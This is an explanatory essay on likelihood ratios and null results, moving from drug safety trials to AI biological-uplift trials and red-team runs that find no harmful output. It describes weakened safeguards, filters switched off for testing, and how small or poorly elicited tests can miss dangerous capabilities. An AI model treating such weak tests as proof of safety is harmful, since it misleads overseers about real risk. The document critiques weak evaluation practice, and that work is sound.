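The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a trial's data support harm or safety. It is the probability of the data if the harm exists, divided by their probability if it doesn't. A ratio below 1 favours safety, a ratio above 1 favours harm, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Multiplying the prior odds of harm by the ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a 50% chance of harm is odds of 1 to 1, and a ratio of 0.1 changes these to 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%.

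Suppose doctors suspect that a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, and nothing else would cause it in these patients. In a trial, none of the 300 patients on the drug has liver failure. The probability of this result is 1 if the drug is harmless and 0.999^300, or 0.74, if the suspicion is right, so the likelihood ratio is 0.74. Someone who started with a 50% chance of harm should lower it only to 43%. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the ratio is 0.999^3,000, or 0.05, and the 50% falls to about 5%.

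The likelihood ratio depends on how many cases the drug would cause, on average, if the suspicion were right. At a suspected rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.3 cases among 300 patients and 3 among 3,000. When no cases occur, the ratio is roughly e^(−expected cases). For 3 expected cases this is 0.05, which is equivalent to the rule of three. If doctors miss half the cases, 3,000 patients provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would with full detection, and the ratio rises to 0.22. If doctors would miss every case, the ratio is 1 however many patients they treat. The same formula works for any run of tests without a failure, including tests of AI models.

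The ratio also depends on the size of the suspected harm. If doctors suspect a rate of 1 in 100, finding no harm in the 300 patients gives a ratio of 0.05 instead of 0.74. So anyone who wants a small trial to look reassuring can compare "no harm" with a very large harm.

### The same p-value with very different evidence

Most harms also occur without the drug, so researchers have to compare two groups. Suppose they want to know whether a drug doubles a risk or doesn't affect it, and the estimated relative risk is exactly 1.0. The p-value is then 1, however many patients took part. The likelihood ratio is

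exp(−(ln 2)² ÷ 2s²)

where s is the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk. If s is 0.5, which corresponds to about 16 cases split evenly, the ratio is 0.38, and the data shift the odds 2.6-fold towards safety. If s is 0.2, which takes about 100 cases, they shift the odds about 400-fold. Both results are "not significant".

In the albiglutide trial, pancreatic cancer and serious gastrointestinal events had similar p-values (0.76 and 0.71) but provided very different amounts of evidence against a doubled risk. The likelihood ratio for a doubled risk versus no effect, calculated from the counts, is 0.74 for pancreatic cancer and about 0.0001 for the gastrointestinal events.

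Even an underpowered trial can provide useful evidence. The clopidogrel trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting a ten-point rise in adverse events, and it found no significant difference in either adverse events or minor bleeding. But patients on clopidogrel had fewer adverse events than patients on placebo, a result about 17 times as likely if the drug makes no difference as if it causes a ten-point rise. The minor bleeding data favour harm, with five cases on clopidogrel and one on aspirin alone, a result about 2.9 times as likely if the drug doubles the risk as if it makes no difference.

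### Non-significant results in efficacy trials

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron, in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results* (2023), calculated likelihood ratios for 169 non-significant main-outcome results from 130 trials. Six leading medical journals had published the trials in 2021. Each ratio compares "no effect" with the benefit that the trial's researchers had assumed when they chose the number of patients. "No effect" is on top of the ratio, so here a high number means that the treatment probably lacks the assumed benefit.

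The median ratio was 116. Ratios were above 10 for 69% of the results and above 100 for 52%. Only 15 results (9%) favoured the treatment. The strongest of these came from a trial of surgery before birth for babies with a hole in the diaphragm. Survival was 27% higher with surgery (interval from 1% lower to 63% higher), and the researchers had planned for a 36% increase. Although the result wasn't significant, the data favoured that benefit over no effect by five to one. Across all 169 results, the p-values correlated only weakly (0.16) with the ratios.

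These likelihood ratios depend heavily on the assumed benefit. A trial of celecoxib in colon cancer had a hazard ratio of 0.89 (0.76 to 1.03), and a trial of a monitoring method in heart failure had 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05). The cancer researchers had assumed a hazard ratio of 0.79, and their data were neutral between that benefit and no effect, with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. The heart failure researchers had assumed a larger benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.70, so their similar result favoured no effect by almost ten to one.

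Perneger and Gayet-Ageron acknowledge that researchers may exaggerate the benefit they expect to justify a trial they can afford. *A new look at p values for randomised clinical trials* (2023), an analysis of 23,551 trials, suggests that this is a serious problem. It estimates that most trials have much less power to detect the real effects of treatments than to detect the effects stated in their plans, and that non-significant results often correspond to important effects. A ratio of 116 may therefore be strong evidence against a benefit that was never likely, while a smaller but worthwhile benefit is still possible. So Perneger and Gayet-Ageron seem too quick to suggest that research on a treatment should probably stop when the ratio is above 100.

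*Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios* (Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues, 2026) used likelihood ratios to assess pooled results from Cochrane reviews with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20. None of 936 results favoured "no effect" over the effect actually observed, because no hypothesis fits the data better than the observed effect. When 732 of the results were tested against effects of a fixed size, 20% favoured "no effect" over a small effect, 55% over a medium one and 75% over a large one.

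The method works equally well for harms, but the 52% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to them. It comes from main outcomes, for which researchers had tried to enroll enough patients. They rarely do this for harms, and they usually don't state in advance how large a harm would matter, so there is no agreed hypothesis to test. In the invented arthritis trial, with 340 patients and no heart attacks in either group, the likelihood ratio for a doubled risk is 0.84. A survey of rare harms would probably include many ratios this close to 1.

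### When high power misleads

Lewis and Viele (2023), in *Revisiting the Analogy Between Clinical Trials and Diagnostic Tests*, treat a negative trial like a negative medical test. Suppose a trial has 80% power to detect a harm. The chance of a non-significant result is 20% if the harm exists and 95% if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.21. If nothing else is known about the result, non-significance should shift the odds almost fivefold towards safety. With 10% power, the ratio would be 0.95, and a non-significant result would barely change the odds.

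But readers usually know more than that, and the details can reverse the conclusion. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (Greenland, 2012) gives a hypothetical example in which an adverse event occurs in 48 of 1,000 patients on a new treatment and 32 of 1,000 on placebo. The p-value is 0.07, and the power to detect a doubled risk is about 87%. By the diagnostic-test reasoning, this result should shift the odds about sevenfold towards safety.

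But the estimated relative risk is 1.5, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.33. Likelihoods depend on distance along a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint between 1 and 2 is about 1.41, so 1.5 is closer to 2. The likelihood ratio is 2.3 in favour of a doubled risk over no effect. The p-value for a doubled risk is 0.20, nearly three times the p-value for no effect. High power makes a result like this less likely to occur, but it doesn't change how to interpret the result once it has occurred.

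In a reply to Greenland, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2016) disputes how much this counts against power analysis, arguing that a non-significant result with high power was only ever supposed to show that an effect is smaller than some stated size, not that it is zero. This defence is fair. In the example, if the true relative risk were 2, about 90% of such trials would give an estimate above 1.5, so there is some evidence that the true value is below 2. But a drug with a relative risk of 1.8, which is also below 2, raises the risk by 80% and isn't safe.

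Greenland also criticises a power calculation from a lawsuit over gabapentin, an anti-epileptic drug. He was a statistical expert for the plaintiffs, who claimed that the drug caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The evidence included 28 placebo-controlled trials with 4,932 patients. Three patients had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, two on gabapentin and one on placebo. An expert for the defence calculated that the trials had 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18.

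The expert assumed that 0.22% of patients on placebo would have an event, a rate taken from trials of all anti-epileptics. The rate in the gabapentin trials was 0.05%. The power to detect a doubled risk was under 25% at the expert's rate and under 10% at the lower one. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 41. The likelihood ratio for a doubled risk against no effect, calculated from how the three cases split between drug and placebo, is 1.0, so the trials were no evidence either way.

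### What people believed beforehand

The likelihood ratio shows how far the data should move a belief, but the conclusion also depends on the starting belief. The starting belief determines most of the answer when there are only three cases, or none, and hardly matters when there is plenty of data.

Evidence about how a drug works can help to set the probability of harm before a trial. Clopidogrel makes blood less likely to clot, so a doctor might reasonably have given an 80% chance that adding it to aspirin at least doubles the risk of minor bleeding. The trial's five cases against one would raise this to about 92%, if the only alternative is that it has no effect. For gabapentin, the FDA had issued an alert about suicidal thoughts and behaviour on anti-epileptics as a class, which gave some reason for concern about every drug in the class. Three cases were too few to strengthen or remove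 that concern. However, the class is an imperfect guide to gabapentin, since only 7% of patients in the gabapentin trials were psychiatric patients, compared with 29% in the others.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much a starting belief can matter when no patient has had an event. The standard contrast agent, used to make scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has this reaction. The rule of three sets the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, 12 times the standard agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues find this limit unrealistic because nobody expected the new agent to be so much worse.

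The researchers use a prior distribution, or prior, which gives the probability of each possible risk before they see the data. Their prior sets the average risk at 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. This type of prior works like a set of earlier patients, to which the researchers add the 167 new ones. The table compares their prior with two others.

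| Prior | Equivalent earlier data | Average risk after 167 clean patients | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every risk from 0 to 100% equally likely | 1 case in 2 patients | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Same average risk as the old agent, held more firmly | 1 case in 667 patients | 0.12% | 0.36% |
| Winkler and colleagues | 0.042 cases in 28 patients | 0.022% | 0.11% |

In the last row, the average risk has fallen to a seventh of the old agent's, on very little evidence. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, 167 patients in a row would still escape harm 78% of the time. Most of the drop comes from the prior. Winkler and colleagues fitted a curve with a neutral-sounding average of 0.15%, but, surely without meaning to, they also assumed a probability of about two-thirds that the risk was below 1 in a million before anyone had received the agent.

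The prior in the first row isn't neutral either, since it gives a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, still prefer it to the other standard priors meant to express ignorance. Winkler and colleagues show that some of those priors can push the upper limit arbitrarily close to zero.

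Using a fixed formula to avoid the choice doesn't help much. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as the best single estimate after n patients without an event. In one of their examples, about 1% of sepsis cases nationally end in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its treatment has none in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they take to suggest that the change reduced the risk. But a hospital with the national rate would have no such deaths in 50 patients about 60% of the time, and the formula would then give the same 0.8% even though the risk had not fallen.

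Priors can also correct an estimate that only looks cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Setting the false-positive rate at the rule-of-three upper limit made a false alarm more likely, so the chance that she had the disorder came out at only 1.8%. With a prior based on medical advice, it was 5.3%.

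### Can companies assume that their drugs are safe?

The obvious objection to priors is that a company could choose one that makes its drug look safe, then present the result as a finding. The contrast agent shows that this could happen without dishonesty, and that few readers would notice. This risk is a good reason not to let a company choose the only prior in an analysis of harms.

It is a weaker reason for avoiding priors altogether. A doctor who reads "no significant difference" as reassurance is relying on a prior too, usually without stating it, and a drug's class and mechanism can raise the prior probability of harm as well as lower it. Researchers can fix the prior before the trial, let people outside the company choose it, and show how the answer changes under a prior that makes harm more likely. They can also report the likelihood ratio separately, for a size of harm chosen in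 advance. As Perneger and Gayet-Ageron point out, readers with different priors can then use the same ratio to reach their own conclusions.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 50%. After 300 patients without a case, the company's estimate falls to 0.7% and the sceptic's to 43%, so they still disagree almost as much as before. After 3,000 patients without a case, the sceptic's estimate is about 5%. The sceptic would need to see about 4,600 patients without a case to reach the 1% the company started with.

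## What do AI trials with human volunteers show when they find no significant effect?

AI developers face a question much like the one about drugs. Before they release a new model, they want to know whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. A dangerous capability test checks whether a model can do something like this itself or help people do it.

The AI trials most like drug trials are uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other tools available. They randomly assign volunteers to use a model or to rely on the internet alone, then compare how well the two groups do. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure a proxy, such as the quality of a written plan or success at laboratory work that takes similar skills but uses harmless materials.

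In an uplift trial the harm is the main outcome, so researchers choose the number of volunteers with it in mind. But the trials still tend to be small, because volunteers, expert graders and security are expensive, and each volunteer may learn something about a dangerous subject. A developer who treats "no significant uplift" as reassurance also has the same incentive as a drug company to run a small trial, because a smaller trial is more likely to produce that result.

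### GPT-4 and the biology experts

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4, an early model behind ChatGPT, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Volunteers had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which volunteers had used GPT-4 scored the answers on a ten-point scale.

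Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

The differences were not significant partly because OpenAI corrected for multiple tests. It tested five measures on each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which could mean as many as 50 tests and a cut-off of 0.001 instead of 0.05. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure.

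The correction makes a real effect much easier to miss in a trial this small. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by 0.7 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test would detect this about 80% of the time at a cut-off of 0.05, but only about a quarter of the time at a cut-off of 0.001.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The correction guards against searching through many unrelated comparisons and reporting whichever looks striking, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Marcus also objected that the groups were very small and that nobody can prove a null hypothesis.

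He was right about the correction, at least for the overall question. It makes sense for identifying which of the 50 differences are real, but it is a poor test of whether GPT-4 helps at all. Still, a significant result for total accuracy would have needed confirming unless OpenAI had chosen it as the main measure in advance.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to tossing five coins and getting all tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If chance had put a few more of the ablest people in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on every task. Marcus also noted that on one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score that OpenAI treated as a cause for concern, compared with 1 of 25 without it. The ratio is 4, but its 95% interval, calculated from the counts, runs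 from about 0.5 to 33, so the result is a good reason to run the larger trial Marcus wanted but supports little else.

"At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant result doesn't provide. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points had barely passed a one-sided test, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. It's hard to say whether a gain of almost two points out of ten would be mild, because OpenAI had no harm margin to compare it with. The company said nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous.

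The researchers' discussion was more cautious than their headline. They wrote that the unrestricted version of GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and that the trial could detect only very large effects. They also warned that standard statistical methods mainly prevent false positives, while a false negative could do far more harm in tests of dangerous AI. The FDA makes the same point about drug safety in E9.

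### Fifteen teams at RAND

RAND, a research organisation, published a similar study in the same month, which Walsh (2024) describes in a critique of both studies. Fifteen teams of three each planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. All had the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert graders' scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a chatbot (p = 0.64).

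According to Walsh, RAND concluded that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh thinks this may overstate the results, since the teams only wrote plans. The small number of teams is also a problem. Even if all 15 had been in a single comparison, eight against seven, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the chatbots raised scores by about one and a half standard deviations or more.

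The graders didn't think any of the plans was likely to succeed, whether or not the team had a chatbot. That judgment is more reassuring than the p-value, though it applies only to those teams and to chatbots from the summer of 2023.

Some teams struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so partway through the study RAND added a team with a lot of experience with language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND took this to mean that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot, but the other teams may also have used their chatbots less effectively than they could have. Trying to bring out a model's best performance in a test is called elicitation. When it is done poorly, a trial can miss a capability that a more skilled user would find.

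### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Both studies tested what people could write down, but Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested what people could do in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with almost no laboratory experience who each worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

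The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The relative risk, meaning the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). A one-sided test of whether the AI group did better gave a p-value of 0.759.

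The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They also surveyed biology experts and forecasters with strong records, whose predictions were lower but still well above the actual success rates. The table compares these expectations with the results and includes an interval for the observed difference, calculated from the counts.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet alone | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
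|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 21.6 points |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 | 15 points |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 points (−10 to 7) |

Under the researchers' plan, about 45 people would have completed the core tasks, but only nine did. The trial therefore provided far less information than one would expect from 153 participants. SMART had a similar problem, with only 16 asthma deaths. Hong and colleagues call the trial of AI use underpowered. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes in the internet group, it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

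These figures avoid the flaw of observed power because they concern effects of a stated size. By the sample size formula for drug trials, a trial with the same 6.6% success rate in the internet group would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would need about 530 per group to reach the 95% power that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes for uplift trials.

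### What the trial ruled out

The last two columns of the table lead to different conclusions. The researchers had assumed that AI would roughly double the success rate, and the trial didn't rule that out, because the interval for the ratio includes a doubling. The data are only about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate. But the interval for the difference stops at about 7 percentage points, so the trial ruled out both the 15-point rise in the forecast and the 21.6-point rise in the plan. The albiglutide trial gave a similar pair of results for pancreatic cancer, another rare outcome.

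Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on how someone uses the result. The difference applies to these volunteers, who had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. A person attempting the same thing in secret would probably have a much lower chance of success. The ratio is more likely to carry over to that person, just as a relative risk is more likely to carry over to patients unlike those in a drug trial, but this trial measured the ratio poorly.

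Other results suggest a benefit. The study had five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second comparison is significant, but leaving out people because of what they did after randomisation can make the groups less alike. The AI group also got further through the steps of each task, on average, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

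Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian hierarchical model, the same general kind that Berry and Berry proposed for adverse events. For a typical task of this sort, the estimated relative chance of success was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval, which is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The probability that AI helped at all was about 85%. The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.

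The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, and it depends on the assumption that AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree. If AI helps a lot with some tasks and not at all with others, the pooled figure is a poor estimate of its effect on either kind.

The table compares some conclusions readers might draw with the results behind them. The interval in the second row is calculated from the counts.

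| Conclusion | Result | Is it justified? |
|---|---|---|
| AI made no significant difference to completing the core tasks | p = 0.759 | Yes, but it commits nobody to much |
| Novices rarely complete the core tasks, even with AI | 5.2% (2% to 13%) | Yes, for these models and eight weeks of work |
| AI "did not substantially increase" completion | Ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Yes if "substantially" means 15 points, no if it means a doubling |
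| AI gives a modest benefit on a typical task | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Probably, though the data also fit no benefit |
| AI doesn't multiply success on a typical task by more than 2.6 | Ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Yes, if the pooling assumptions hold |

The quotation comes from the paper's abstract, where Hong and colleagues then mention a modest benefit. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, likewise describes a "positive trend" that wasn't statistically significant. Both descriptions are much better than a bare "no significant difference".

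The second row of the table is the trial's firmest result. The forecasters thought 27% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI, and the upper limit is less than half of that. One of the trial's senior authors reports, in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable even if AI made some difference, because they had underestimated how hard the work was.

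The same post warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because many volunteers are slow to learn how to use it well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though the models could have used photographs to help troubleshoot. The evidence is mixed, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't noticeably better at growing cells.

### Were the volunteers or the models at fault?

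One popular explanation for the result was that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this idea.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, give another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They studied the volunteers' conversations with the models, concentrating on the one task that the AI group completed less often than the internet group. Before the hands-on part of this task, volunteers had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them. They could make both choices entirely on a computer, so AI should have been especially useful.

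In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task. That made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, and only some of those were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks, they found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, 23 of them among the 56. Another four of the 56 had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, so the success rate there was 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

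Sixty people had requested materials of some kind. If all of them had made the right choices and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted the models' mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work. The 41% also doesn't measure uplift, because it covers only the AI group.

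Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much less well. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody has run one yet. Null results about AI can go out of date in a way that drug trial results don't. Salmeterol was the same drug in 2003 as in 1993, so evidence from the first trial still applied to it, whereas an AI model may be out of date before the researchers publish. According to the METR post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the volunteers were in the laboratory.

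### A large effect on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a large and clearly significant effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their volunteers were also novices and used models of about the same age, but they answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe the volunteers with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, which slightly overstates the effect, since 17% is about 3.4 times 5%. Starting from 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with AI, so even the lower limit more than doubles accuracy.

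This study had only 57 volunteers, about a third as many as Active Site. It could still detect an effect because volunteers answered many questions and the effect was large. But it was less rigorous in some ways. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI, and only the other 47 were randomly assigned to one or the other. Because so many of the answers came from ten people, it is hard to know how well the result applies to other novices.

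On one of the eight sets of tasks, the AI group did no better (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help to find it. If so, uplift depends on what the comparison group has, and a developer could eliminate it by giving that group better resources than a real attacker would have.

The two trials measured different skills, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that in 2025 AI was much better at helping novices answer questions than at helping them complete laboratory work. Someone who read only one of the trials could easily have been too relaxed or too alarmed. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Like the volunteers at RAND, these novices weren't getting the full benefit of the models, so a skilled user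 may see an even larger effect.

### More volunteers, and fewer

Later in 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of them then at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported a much larger trial of an unreleased model. In the trial, 527 volunteers wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used AI from the start, one never used it, and one wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

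Under the researchers' rule for "material uplift", AI had to significantly improve at least one measure of a plan's quality, both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones, after correction for multiple tests. Each improvement also had to be at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met the rule. Gupta and colleagues report that developers then changed the model's training and filters, and that the model no longer met the rule when they tested it again.

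Setting the rule in advance was a clear improvement on earlier trials, but the rule reverses the burden of proof used with a harm margin. With a margin, a drug fails unless the company shows that any harm is small, whereas under this rule a model passes unless researchers show that the uplift is large. Suppose AI truly improves plans on some measure by exactly 10% of the scale. Chance would push the observed improvement below 10% about half the time in each comparison, so if the two comparisons were independent, the measure would meet the rule at most a quarter of the time, however many people took part. Having many measures makes it more likely that at least one meets the rule, but the correction for multiple tests makes it less likely.

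For biological and nuclear plans, then, "no material uplift" means that the researchers didn't demonstrate a large improvement, though there may have been one. The rule could also raise false alarms. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

Reflection, a company whose models anyone can download and run, describes another very small trial, from November 2026, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Ten people without scientific training used its new model, Beam, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi users. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, a difference due mainly to one Kimi user who scored 56.

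Reflection acknowledged that the trial was very small and the difference not significant, but concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial couldn't have shown this however many volunteers it had, because nobody in it used only the internet. Like PRECISION, which compared celecoxib only with other painkillers, it could at best rank the products it compared.

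The trial was also too small to show that high scores are rare. When one of ten people scores above zero, the 95% interval for the true share runs from under 1% to about 45%. Reflection treated the score of 56 as an outlier that made the averages hard to interpret, which is fair for comparing the two models. But that score may be the trial's most important result for judging danger, because one person who succeeds could be enough to cause a disaster.

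## What does a run of AI tests with no dangerous output show?

Developers also test models directly, without volunteers. They give a model a set of prompts (questions or instructions) that ask for something harmful, then count the harmful outputs. In red-teaming, people or other AI models keep changing their prompts to find ones that produce harmful output. Either kind of test can end with a count of zero, which has the same limits as a drug trial in which no patient has the harmful event being studied.

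### 520 prompts and a million uses

AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model answers each request once and none of the answers is harmful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful outputs is 3/520, or about 0.6%. The exact figure is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

A rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 harmful outputs in a million similar uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero. To bring the upper limit down to 10 in a million, the developer would need to run about 300,000 prompts without a harmful output.

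Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model that sometimes produces harmful outputs would produce none during a test. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company that might benefit from demand for more testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

| True rate of harmful outputs | Harmful outputs in a million uses | Chance of a clean run, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
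|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually produce no harmful outputs on it.

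### Strong evidence about common harms

Kaur measures the strength of a clean run with a likelihood ratio, comparing a model that has a harm rate of p with one that is half as harmful. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ for the first model and (1 − p/2)ⁿ for the second, so the ratio is

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

When p is small, this ratio is close to e^(−np/2). With 520 prompts and a rate of 1 in 100, it is 0.07, so a clean run shifts the odds about 14-fold towards the safer model. At 1 in 1,000 the ratio is 0.77, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.97, so a clean run provides almost no evidence.

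Solving the same formula for n gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen ratio, which Kaur calls τ:

n ≈ 2 × ln(1/τ) ÷ p

A tenfold shift in the odds towards safety takes 458 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, but about 46,000 at 1 in 10,000. The shift a decision requires depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is the more harmful one, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should wait for a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at 1 in 100 and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000.

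The two models in this comparison are fairly hard to tell apart, because even the "safe" one produces some harmful outputs. If the "safe" model never produced any, the ratio for 520 prompts and a harmful-output rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, which still isn't much evidence.

Kaur also assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and concludes that for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000, no feasible clean run could even halve the odds. That limit is arbitrary, and OpenAI has analysed more than a million conversations in one project. But a limit of a million would only lower the threshold to about 1 in 720,000, a rate that would still produce about 1,400 harmful outputs in a billion uses.

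Kaur claims that at a rate of 1 in 100 with 520 prompts, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. Both results favour safety, though many readers will assume that the harmful output counts against the model. The more harmful model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and the safer one between two and three, so seeing only one is also evidence for the safer model. At 1 in 1,000, one harmful output does count against the model, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run.

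### Is the new model safer than the old one?

Developers often want to compare two models, which usually takes more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is low. Kaur calculated the power of the eight test sets to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 15% to 59%, and was 23% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model with a one-sided test and about 4,670 with a two-sided test, which matches the sample size formula for drug trials.

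The harm rates in this calculation are assumptions, so the power depends only on the number of prompts. The test set with the lowest power, XSTest (250 prompts), checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the one with the highest, SafetyBench (2,100), is a multiple-choice exam, so neither counts harmful outputs. The range therefore describes what tests of these sizes could detect and isn't a ranking of the eight test sets.

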